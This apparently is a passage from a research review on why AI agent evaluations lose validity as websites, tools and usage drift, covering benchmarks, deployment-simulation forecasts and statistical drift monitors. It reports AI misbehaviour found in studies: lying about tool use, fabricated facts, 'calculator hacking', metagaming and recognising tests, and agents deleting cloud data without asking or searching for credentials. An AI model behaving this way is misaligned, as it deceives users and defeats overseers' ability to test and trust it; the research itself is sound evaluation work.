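Redesigns are the obvious danger for agents that use websites. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modelled on different eras of web design. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version, but a search box may move to the bottom of the page, a table of contents may disappear, or a pop-up advertisement may cover the screen. People completed about 97% of the tasks on every version.

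The agents ran on small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their scores depended heavily on how the harness presented each page. Qwen-3 VL 8B, which accepts images, succeeded on between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version, when it received marked screenshots (pictures of the page with its usable elements labeled). When it received the page's code instead, it succeeded on between 20.4% and 27.8%. A redesign usually changes a page's appearance more than its underlying text, which probably explains much of the difference.

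With plain screenshots, the model's score varied by only one point. This doesn't show that the model is robust, because it completed less than 1% of the tasks and its score had almost no room to fall.

Ishmam and Marino also trained a text model, Qwen-3 4B, on example runs from particular versions. Version 1 is the oldest design, version 5 resembles a current commercial site, and version 6 is mostly a cleaner, minimal design.

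| Versions used in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

After training on version 1 alone, the model's success rate fell steadily from 23.0% on that version to 9.7% on version 5. The untrained model showed no similar decline, so the difficulty of the later designs alone does not explain the drop. Compared with the untrained model, training raised the success rate by one percentage point on version 1 and lowered it by nine on version 5.

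Training on five versions raised scores on every version, including version 6, which was left out of training. It also used roughly five times as many example runs, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than its variety. The small difference between scores on version 6 and on the others is better evidence that the skill transfers.

An agent released today won't encounter several eras' worth of web design changes within a year. The specially trained model's score fell by about 4 points from version 1 to version 2, and the change between those versions may be larger than an ordinary redesign. Current commercial agents also start from much higher scores, so the finding that scores fall is more likely to apply to them than the size of the drops.

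*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tests changes closer to everyday redesigns. On its imitation shops and booking sites, one setting can replace a pop-up calendar with a typed date field without changing the request or the conditions for success. The paper defines the sensitivity gap for each such control as the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the variants. The published results combine original and variant tasks, so readers cannot yet calculate the gap from them.

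In these results, GPT-5.6-luna completed 59% of the tasks with one harness and 80% with another. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) likewise found that models that score high with a favourable interface can score much lower when it changes. An estimate of how much a model's score falls when software changes could therefore be far off if it ignores the harness.

### New names, extra tools and longer procedures

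Many agents work through tools rather than web pages. A tool is a function with a name, a description and arguments. A booking tool, for example, might take a restaurant, a time and a number of guests. The company that supplies the tool can change its name, description or arguments.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 tasks, making one type of change to its tools at a time. Altered tool descriptions, including some with out-of-date examples, lowered its score by 1.3 percentage points, and renamed or reordered arguments lowered it by 0.7. Adding one tool whose description overlapped with the correct tool's lowered it by 4.7. The two smaller drops amount to about four and two tasks, and could easily be chance. The larger one suggests that an agent can get worse when a supplier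 adds a feature without changing existing ones.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked whether their changes were realistic by comparing them with 11 entries from the public change logs of Notion and Stripe, two companies whose services other software often calls. Six entries directly matched changes in the experiment, three were close, and two were larger restructurings that the experiment did not cover.

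Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested such restructurings by offering agents the same actions through up to 32 different sets of tools. A program translated each call back into the underlying action. Across eleven models and 2,748 tasks, success rates ranged from zero to 97% depending on the tool set.

Reordering arguments or removing descriptions barely changed the nine open models' scores. Merging all the functions in a domain into one large tool lowered their scores by a median of 19 points, while splitting tools into narrower ones lowered them only slightly. The largest drops came from procedures that spread one action over several dependent calls. Booking a restaurant, for example, could require opening a reservation, entering each detail separately and then confirming. Some of these procedures reduced many older models' scores almost to zero,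 though the newest open models handled them.

Researchers can measure this kind of sensitivity without running a full test. Liu and colleagues found that about 100 tasks per tool set were enough to rank the sets nearly as the full test did, with a correlation of 0.81. Checks that used simple instructions instead of real tasks reached only 0.52 to 0.57.

The harness can also correct some of these failures. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a program that checks each call against the current list of tools and, if the call is invalid, returns the specific error so the agent can try again. On one benchmark, it recovered 19 of the 22 failures caused by the changes, and on another, 33 of 45. A second attempt without the error message helped very little. The program does not catch valid calls with the wrong content.

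### What training in a fixed environment does

Developers often train agents in the same kind of closed environment that evaluators use for testing. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of this training on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. They trained one copy to imitate successful runs and another by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Both improved steadily in the fixed environment, and neither had trouble with simple format changes.

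When a tool replied that it was obsolete and named its replacement, the copy of the model trained by reinforcement learning usually switched, while the copy trained by imitation often carried on as if the call had worked. The imitation-trained copy scored 45 points below the baseline for the unchanged environment, compared with 8.5 points below for the model before training. Both copies did badly when the tools had to run in the reverse of the order the copies had learned. When a necessary tool failed completely, the reinforcement-trained copy often acknowledged the failure and then made up an answer.

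Singh and colleagues saw a similar effect in their terminal tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones, so the drop caused by a change grew from 29 points to 46. A new version of an agent can therefore score higher in the sandbox, yet its result can stay valid for less time if training raised its sensitivity to changes more than it raised its safety margin.

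Varied training can reverse much of this drop. When Singh and colleagues replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones, success on altered test tasks rose to 27.6%, with almost no loss on unchanged ones. When Lv and colleagues added disturbed examples to the training data, the copy trained by imitation cut its shortfall on obsolete tools from 45 points to 5. It also began to report fatal failures nearly every time, which it had almost never done before.

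The benefit of training may not extend to every kind of change. Liu and colleagues found that training restored performance under the kinds of change in the training data, and under new combinations of them, but not under kinds absent from it. The results of Lv and colleagues fit this pattern. Training only on unexpected replies from tools nearly eliminated the loss from obsolete tools, yet the model still reported just 1.7% of fatal failures. Preparing an agent for unforeseen changes is much harder than preparing it for ones a developer can anticipate, such as a renamed tool or a longer procedure.

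### Which changes matter, and for which models

Across these experiments, scores fall most when a change breaks a step in the agent's plan: a command stops working, one action becomes several, the order of actions reverses, or a similar tool appears beside the right one. New names and wording usually lower scores only slightly. For the booking agent, one new deposit step may matter more than fifty renamed buttons, which is another reason not to measure drift by counting changed interfaces.

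Agents may miss changes that don't produce an error. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. The log files with the new encoding are an example, because the search ran normally and returned a number. Similarly, if a restaurant site began to show times in a different time zone, a booking agent might make every booking for the wrong hour.

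This evidence comes mostly from changes that researchers designed. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that robustness studies have concentrated on artificial or temporary changes and neglected the lasting differences that build up as an application adapts to each user. Other projects have begun to work with sequences of versions. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) specifies what each new version adds, reorganises or retires, while keeping the tasks valid. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests agents across successive versions of servers that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Sequences like these should make it easier to estimate how much agents' scores fall with each update.

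Stronger models generally seem less sensitive to these changes. On Endless Terminals, the four models with the highest original scores lost between 17% and 34% of their successes, while the other three lost between 51% and 63%. The same division appears on the other two task sets. Within the stronger group, though, a model's original score poorly predicts how much it loses. GPT-5.5 lost the smallest share on TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2, but on Endless Terminals, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both lost less than GPT-5.5.

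GPT-5.5's relative performance is hard to judge. AGNI targeted assumptions from GPT-5.5's runs, which puts it at a disadvantage, but then kept only changes that GPT-5.5 could sometimes overcome, which favours it. The version tested dates from April 2026, and later models may adapt better.

The scores of newer commercial models can also change when their tools do. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points when Chattopadhyay and colleagues changed its tools' descriptions and arguments and added distracting tools. The score of the much newer GPT-6 Luna varied by 32 points across Liu and colleagues' equivalent tool sets. The most likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues changed far more of the interface.

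## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after release?

Researchers designed most of the changes in those experiments. To find out how much ordinary change matters, a developer can forecast how often a new model will misbehave and compare that with how often it does after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for several models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, deployment simulation, replays past conversations up to a certain point and has the new model write the next reply.

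### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Evaluators pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply in an imitation of ChatGPT's normal setting.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
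4. A grading model counts each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast, and the evaluators freeze the grading instructions.
5. After release, the same grading model counts the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model.

Such a test uses real requests in their real proportions, which few sandboxes can offer. The test is still closed, because the earlier conversation is fixed and no user reads the new reply.

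Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven categories concern what the model says to users, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. The data cover only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files.

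The GPT-5.4 forecasts used conversations from 11 December to 31 January to predict outcomes from 12 to 26 March. If conversations were spread evenly within each period, those used for the forecasts were on average about ten weeks older than those used to measure the outcomes.

The team reconstructed its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts before release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the forecasts behind the main results without knowing the outcomes, but not entirely before release.

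### How close the forecasts came

The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
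| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases and 20 categories, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others. A forecaster who knows only which kinds are common will already get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

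Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast, but the results did not support it. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This pattern is hard to use because nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. Selecting the categories with large changes afterwards also guarantees that the no-change forecast does badly on them.

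The simulation predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content, which uses challenging prompts from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%). The challenging prompts got it right in 7 (54%), about as often as guessing would. Three of their six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the rate in use moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000.

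The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as though it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

With errors like these, a developer needs a safety margin that multiplies the forecast. Suppose OpenAI would not release a model that produced harassment in more than 50 of every 100,000 replies (an invented limit). GPT-5.4 would have passed with a forecast of 36.5, but its true rate after release was 63.4. If OpenAI had assumed that the true rate could be four times the forecast, that margin would have covered the true rate in 19 of the 20 categories, all except calculator hacking.

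### An unfaithful test or a changed world?

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages from its own conversations after release. The two simulations used the same model and the same test environment, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. A difference between the second simulation and actual use comes from the test environment. (Evaluators can apply this kind of comparison more generally.) In ratios:

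forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ second simulation) × (second simulation ÷ actual rate)

The two errors can partly cancel, if one makes the forecast too high and the other makes it too low.

Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. If it had matched deployment perfectly, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for an error of at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, which they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem because a web search in a replayed conversation may return different pages from the ones the user would have seen.

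A test environment that doesn't match deployment makes a result inaccurate from the first day, whereas a shift in users' conversations makes an accurate result go out of date. For ChatGPT over about ten weeks, the shift in conversations was the smaller problem. This is fairly strong evidence in favour of fixed tests, because the shift partly reflects how people responded to GPT-5.4 itself, as well as outside changes.

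However, the outcomes come only from the second and third weeks after release, too early to catch a response like that of the German petrol stations, which took a year. The split may also count some drift as poor fidelity. If the simulated tools or instructions were out of date compared with those in ChatGPT, the split would attribute the resulting error to the test environment.

### Change within a single release

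Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour while one model stayed in use. The median variation within a release was larger than the median change between releases. In the most changeable categories, however, rates changed more between releases than within them, so the biggest changes came with new models.

The model's behaviour varied from week to week, but the data can't separate the effects of changes around the system, such as how people used it, from the effects of changes to the system itself. OpenAI was updating the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and making other adjustments. The system prompt is part of the harness, so these updates changed the system under test.

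Chance probably adds to the variation. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks. If they were evenly spread, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice a week, and its weekly rate could easily double by chance.

Williams and colleagues sampled old conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

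### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside evaluators usually can't see a developer's recent conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data.

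The average error was only 40% larger with conversations that were about two years old. Those conversations also came from people who volunteered their chats for publication, and who may ask for different things than other users.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six categories they consider closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were far larger than in the others (about 37 times as large on one raw measure), which the average does not show. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges and contains little work with tools. People's ordinary questions seem to have changed slowly, while the tasks they give agents have changed a great deal. An old set of requests may therefore be adequate for testing a chatbot but nearly useless for testing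 an agent.

Old requests can still reveal new faults. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, yet the model did it about as often when replying to old WildChat requests as it did in real use. Williams and colleagues report that the automated audit of simulated conversations would also have found the behaviour before release. That is one success with a fairly common fault, so it is little evidence of how well the audit would find a rare one.

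### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness can also make a forecast too optimistic, if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. OpenAI reports that such awareness has affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored.

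| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 16.91% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
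| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0.84% |

Scheming here means secretly working against the developers' intentions, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. The conventional tests contained obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

A model's ability to recognise a test matters more for some tests than for others. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every mathematics problem as a test when asked, but it rarely thought about the grading while solving one. In the scheming tests, it stated that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in the simulation. A low rate of scheming in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

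Newer models may be better at recognising tests, at least in long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes a simulation based on coding work by OpenAI's staff. GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated runs, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 2.8%. The rate in the original runs was 0.76%, but those runs came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. The card also reports almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated work.

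### Imitating tools

A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Because an unreleased model could damage live systems, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' outputs. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees.

On its own, the imitation was poor. A judge model saw a real run and a simulated one side by side and had to pick the real one, and it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. Williams and colleagues then gave the simulator four aids:

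- the original run, so that it could repeat the same reply to the same call;
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in which it could execute commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their replies;
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as it would by guessing.

The realism here mostly means matching the past. The first three aids recreate the tools as they were, and even if a judge can't tell the copy from the original, the tools may be different next month. The experiments with altered command lines and tool sets showed how much an agent's success can depend on such changes, which a replay of old runs doesn't include. The original run also helps less when the new model takes a very different route from the old one.

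Replay is similarly limited in capturing how people respond to a new model. The user's earlier messages were responses to the old model, and the test ends before the user can respond to the new one. If users learned over several weeks to trust GPT-5.4 with riskier requests, a forecast based on GPT-5.2's conversations would not reflect that change. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates, which suggests that the omission matters little in ordinary chat. It may matter more with agents that work for hours. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to a long-running model after limited internal use exposed failures that tests before release had missed.

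OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but checking them has been difficult. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave estimates for GPT-5.5 based on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and called the method experimental. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), by July OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare those estimates with GPT-5.5's rates in use. To learn from its forecasts, a developer has to keep running the old measuring procedure alongside the improved one.

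The newer simulation seems more faithful. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2. The company also now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that a bias affecting both largely cancels. From this comparison, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

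OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Astra more often searched for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI cautions that its employees use the model differently from outside customers, so the result mainly indicates risk inside the company.

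OpenAI does not seem to have published outcomes for either of these forecasts, and no other developer seems to have published a comparable check. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that relies on invented scenarios, and the two rankings of these 11 were nearly the same. But both rankings come from tests, and only the companies' private records could show whether either one matches how the models behave after release.

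## How can evaluators check whether the environment has stayed the same?

OpenAI checked its forecasts against real conversations once per release, a few weeks afterward. A company that relies on a test result for a year needs to keep checking it. When results get worse, the company also has to find out whether the environment, the model or the scoring changed, or whether the drop happened by chance.

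### Assumptions with numbers attached

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers who use evaluations to argue that a system is safe should publish the argument's assumptions, justify each one and let outside experts review the justifications. One such assumption is that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous tasks they stand for. Barnett and Thiergart would still run an evaluation whose assumptions nobody can justify, but they would not accept it as an argument for safety. Their list of assumptions, which they describe as incomplete, does not include the assumption that the environment stays the same.

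An assumption about the environment can be well justified on the day of release and false six months later, so evaluators need to pair each assumption with a measurement that will change if the assumption fails. Engineers of automated vehicles call this a safety performance indicator. Each indicator is tied to one claim in the safety argument and has a threshold beyond which the claim no longer holds. A list for the booking agent might look like this (the thresholds are invented).

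| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold for a new test |
|---|---|---|
| The site keeps the same booking steps | Median number of steps in a completed booking | Up by 2 |
| Restaurants rarely ask for deposits | Share of bookings that reach a payment form | 3% |
| Users check the agent's work | Share of confirmations that users open within a day | Below 70% |
| Few diners use booking agents | Agents' share of all bookings in a city | 10% |
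| Attackers mostly ignore the agent | Listings with hidden instructions, per 10,000 visited | Twice the level at release |

The company can track all of these indicators without knowing whether a booking succeeded, so they can give a warning before failures rise. The fourth is included because, in the hoarding example, a company watching only its own failure rate would have noticed nothing until the city reached its tipping point.

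Thresholds are a weak point in current practice. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports that participants wanted agreed baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Some also found it unclear how to respond once a monitor flagged an anomaly. It probably helps to write down the response alongside the threshold, before a product launch can influence the decision.

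The list of assumptions can start from successful test runs, which is where the AGNI method looks for unstated ones. But it will omit any that nobody thought of, so the company also has to watch the agent's results.

### Crossing models with environments

Suppose the company's agent scored 90% in last year's test and 83% this year, with a new model and an up-to-date copy of the site. Either change, or both, could have caused the drop. The company can find out which by running both models in both environments.

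| | Old environment | New environment | Effect of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 82% | −8 points |
| New model | 94% | 83% | −11 points |
| New model's advantage | +4 points | +1 point | −3 points |

The new model is better in both environments. The site's changes lowered the old model's score by 8 points and the new model's by 11. The difference between these effects, −3 points, is the interaction, and it means the new model is more sensitive to the changes. Training in a fixed environment could produce this pattern, as it did for the terminal agents.

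Because the model and environment interact, how much of the 7-point fall is due to the environment depends on which one changes first. If the company changes the model first, that adds 4 points, and the environment change then subtracts 11. If it changes the environment first, that subtracts 8 points, and the model change then adds 1.

With 1,000 independent tasks in each cell, the sampling error is about 3 points either way on each environment effect and about 4 points on the interaction. Changes to the site have clearly made booking harder, but the interaction could easily be due to chance. Distinguishing a 3-point interaction from zero at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 1,900 tasks per cell. Running both models on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed, because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other.

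The comparison works only if the company has kept the old model and a snapshot of the old site. The snapshot is easy to store, but a supplier may retire the old model. If the company has the old model but no snapshot, it can still use that model's recorded score of 90% and test both models in the new environment. It can then measure how the change in environment affected the old model and how much better the new model performs now, but not the interaction between model and environment. OpenAI used the same logic to split its forecast errors, holding the model fixed while the conversations changed.

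The company can run an inexpensive routine check with only one frozen agent. Every week, it gives the agent the same 200 requests on the live site and stops each run just before the final confirmation. Because neither the agent nor the requests change, a lasting fall in the score must come from the site or from how the company scores the runs. The check doesn't cover the deposits and cancellations that follow a booking, because no booking goes through.

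### Tests that can be read at any time

Repeating a check every week raises the chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, a significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if it is run once, and each repetition adds another chance of one. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a method it describes as standard in industry, which repeats a test on a rolling window with every new observation. The method raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing ever changed.

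Sequential tests avoid this, and the easiest way to understand them is as a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the booking agent fails more than 5% of the time. Whenever a booking fails, her money doubles. Whenever one succeeds, she loses about 5.3% of it. If the failure rate is exactly 5%, the game is fair, because her money is multiplied on average by

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

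If the agent fails less than 5% of the time, she loses money on average. She can expect to make money only if it fails more often than that, so her wealth measures the evidence that the failure rate is above 5%.

In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that a gambler in a fair game has at most an α chance of ever multiplying her stake by 1/α. Whatever rule she uses to stop, she can't expect to leave with more than the $1 she brought. If she stops when she reaches $20, and this happens with probability q, her expected wealth is at least 20q dollars, so q can't be more than 1/20. The company can therefore check her wealth after every booking, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm at $20. If the failure rate never exceeds 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

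If the failure rate is 10% from the start, she reaches $20 after about 155 bookings on average. At 20%, it takes about 35. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise shows that, for changes that hurt a deployed model, the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

The gambler does much worse if the failure rate rises late. After 300 bookings at a healthy 2% failure rate, she typically has less than a thousandth of a cent left. If failures then rise to 10%, she needs more than 500 bookings just to get back to $1. The usual remedy is to bring in a new gambler with $1 at every booking and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the target. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually occur, though on average not before 1/α bookings. With a target of $1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 bookings, and the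 company would detect a jump to 10% after roughly 300 bookings.

### Harmful changes and harmless ones

A monitor that reacts to any change will react constantly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that stays quiet unless the error rate rises by more than a chosen tolerance:

1. Estimate the error rate on test data from before release, and take the upper end of its confidence interval.
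2. Add the tolerance, for example 5 percentage points.
3. As results come in from deployment, keep updating a lower limit on the current error rate that holds at all times simultaneously.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit passes the sum from step 2.

The tolerance does the same job as the safety margin in the earlier bound on the period of validity.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a program that recognises handwritten digits, using images that were blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with zigzag lines. Shifting the digit looks like the mildest change to a person, but it was the only one that consistently did serious harm to accuracy. A monitor that compared only the images would have had reason to raise an alarm for all three. For the same reason, a change in what customers ask of the booking agent isn't evidence that its test result has expired.

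The test is weaker when the environment keeps drifting, because it then tracks the average error since monitoring began, and low error rates in earlier months can hide a later increase. If the booking agent fails 2% of the time for six months and 10% after that, at a steady volume of bookings, the running average doesn't pass 5% until 3.6 months after the increase. Restarting the average periodically would help.

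A bigger difficulty is that evaluators need to know which results were wrong to run the test. Some booking failures come to light the same evening, when the restaurant has no record of the customer, but the company never learns of others. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring, because they are often late, expensive or unavailable. One response is to have a cheap automatic judge score everything and use an expensive judge on a sample to correct those scores. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this approach to detect harmful shifts while limiting false alarms. In Li's experiments, the method detected a fall in quality at roughly a third of the cost of using the expensive judge every time.

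The fall in quality that Li studied affected only one topic. A monitor of the overall average missed the mild version no matter how much of the data the expensive judge scored, but separate monitors for each topic detected it. A booking company would similarly want to monitor large groups, late bookings and individual restaurant chains separately, and to make each threshold stricter to allow for the number of monitors.

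### What kind of change was it?

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two monitors side by side to diagnose a change. One tracks only the inputs, and the other tracks how well the predictions fit the outcomes. The paper's example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records. If the hospital begins to see more young adults, for whom the model already predicts well, the method reweights its old data to match the new patients and raises no alarm. If the hospital begins to see much older patients than any in the training data, reweighting can't repair the predictions, and both monitors react. If a new strain makes children unusually ill, the patients look the same as before, so only the prediction monitor reacts.

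On three real datasets with artificial changes of this last kind, the method raised an alarm after 116 to 190 observations on average. A method that tracked the error directly, with the same limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803. Much of this speed advantage depends on the strict requirement never to raise a false alarm. When both methods only had to keep false alarms rare on average, direct tracking was about as fast on one dataset and up to a third slower on the others.

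Customers' requests are inputs to the booking agent. If it starts to fail on ordinary requests, something other than the customers has probably changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, as well as in the requests, drift can arise in the model, the tools, the sources a system searches, its users' feedback or the rules on what it may refuse.

Scores can also change because the judge has changed. Companies often use a language model to score their system's answers, and the judge's supplier can update it without notice. Li's solution is to have the current judge rescore, at regular intervals, some of a set of anchors, which are old answers that people have already scored. Changes to the product don't affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. The method uses a second bet to detect this. If that bet raises an alarm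 before the product's alarm or soon after, the method attributes the change to the judge.

Li tested this by replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another partway through. With 200 anchors, one scored after every fifth item, the method detected the new judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, after about 500 items. With 50 anchors, one scored after every twentieth item, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Too few anchors can also produce a wrong diagnosis. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, using 50 anchors led the method to wrongly attribute the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, which never happened with 200. Monitoring with 200 anchors cost about 64% as much in total as having the expensive judge score everything.

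Anchors are valid only if the people who scored them would give the same scores today. If customers come to expect an agent to handle deposits without asking, last year's human scores will be too high, and people will have to score the anchors again.

### How much old data to use

Once evaluators suspect that the environment is drifting, they have to decide how far back their data should go. Including older results makes the estimate less noisy, but those results come from an environment that has since changed.

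Suppose the company runs N tests a month and averages the last r months. The sampling error is c ÷ √(Nr), where c is the standard deviation of a single result. If the environment changes the success rate by at most Δ a month, the average is out of date by at most Δr. The total error is therefore at most about

c ÷ √(Nr) + Δr

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best window:

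r = (c ÷ (2Δ√N))^(2/3)

For a pass-or-fail test, c is at most 0.5. With c at 0.5, 100 tests a month and a drift of 1 percentage point a month, as in the earlier example, the best window is about 1.8 months.

| Months of data | Sampling error | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 points | 0.5 points | 7.6 points |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
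| 6 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 12.0 | 13.4 |

Using one to three months of data is nearly as good as the best choice, so a rough guess at the drift is enough. A full year of data is worse than two weeks, even though it contains 24 times as many tests.

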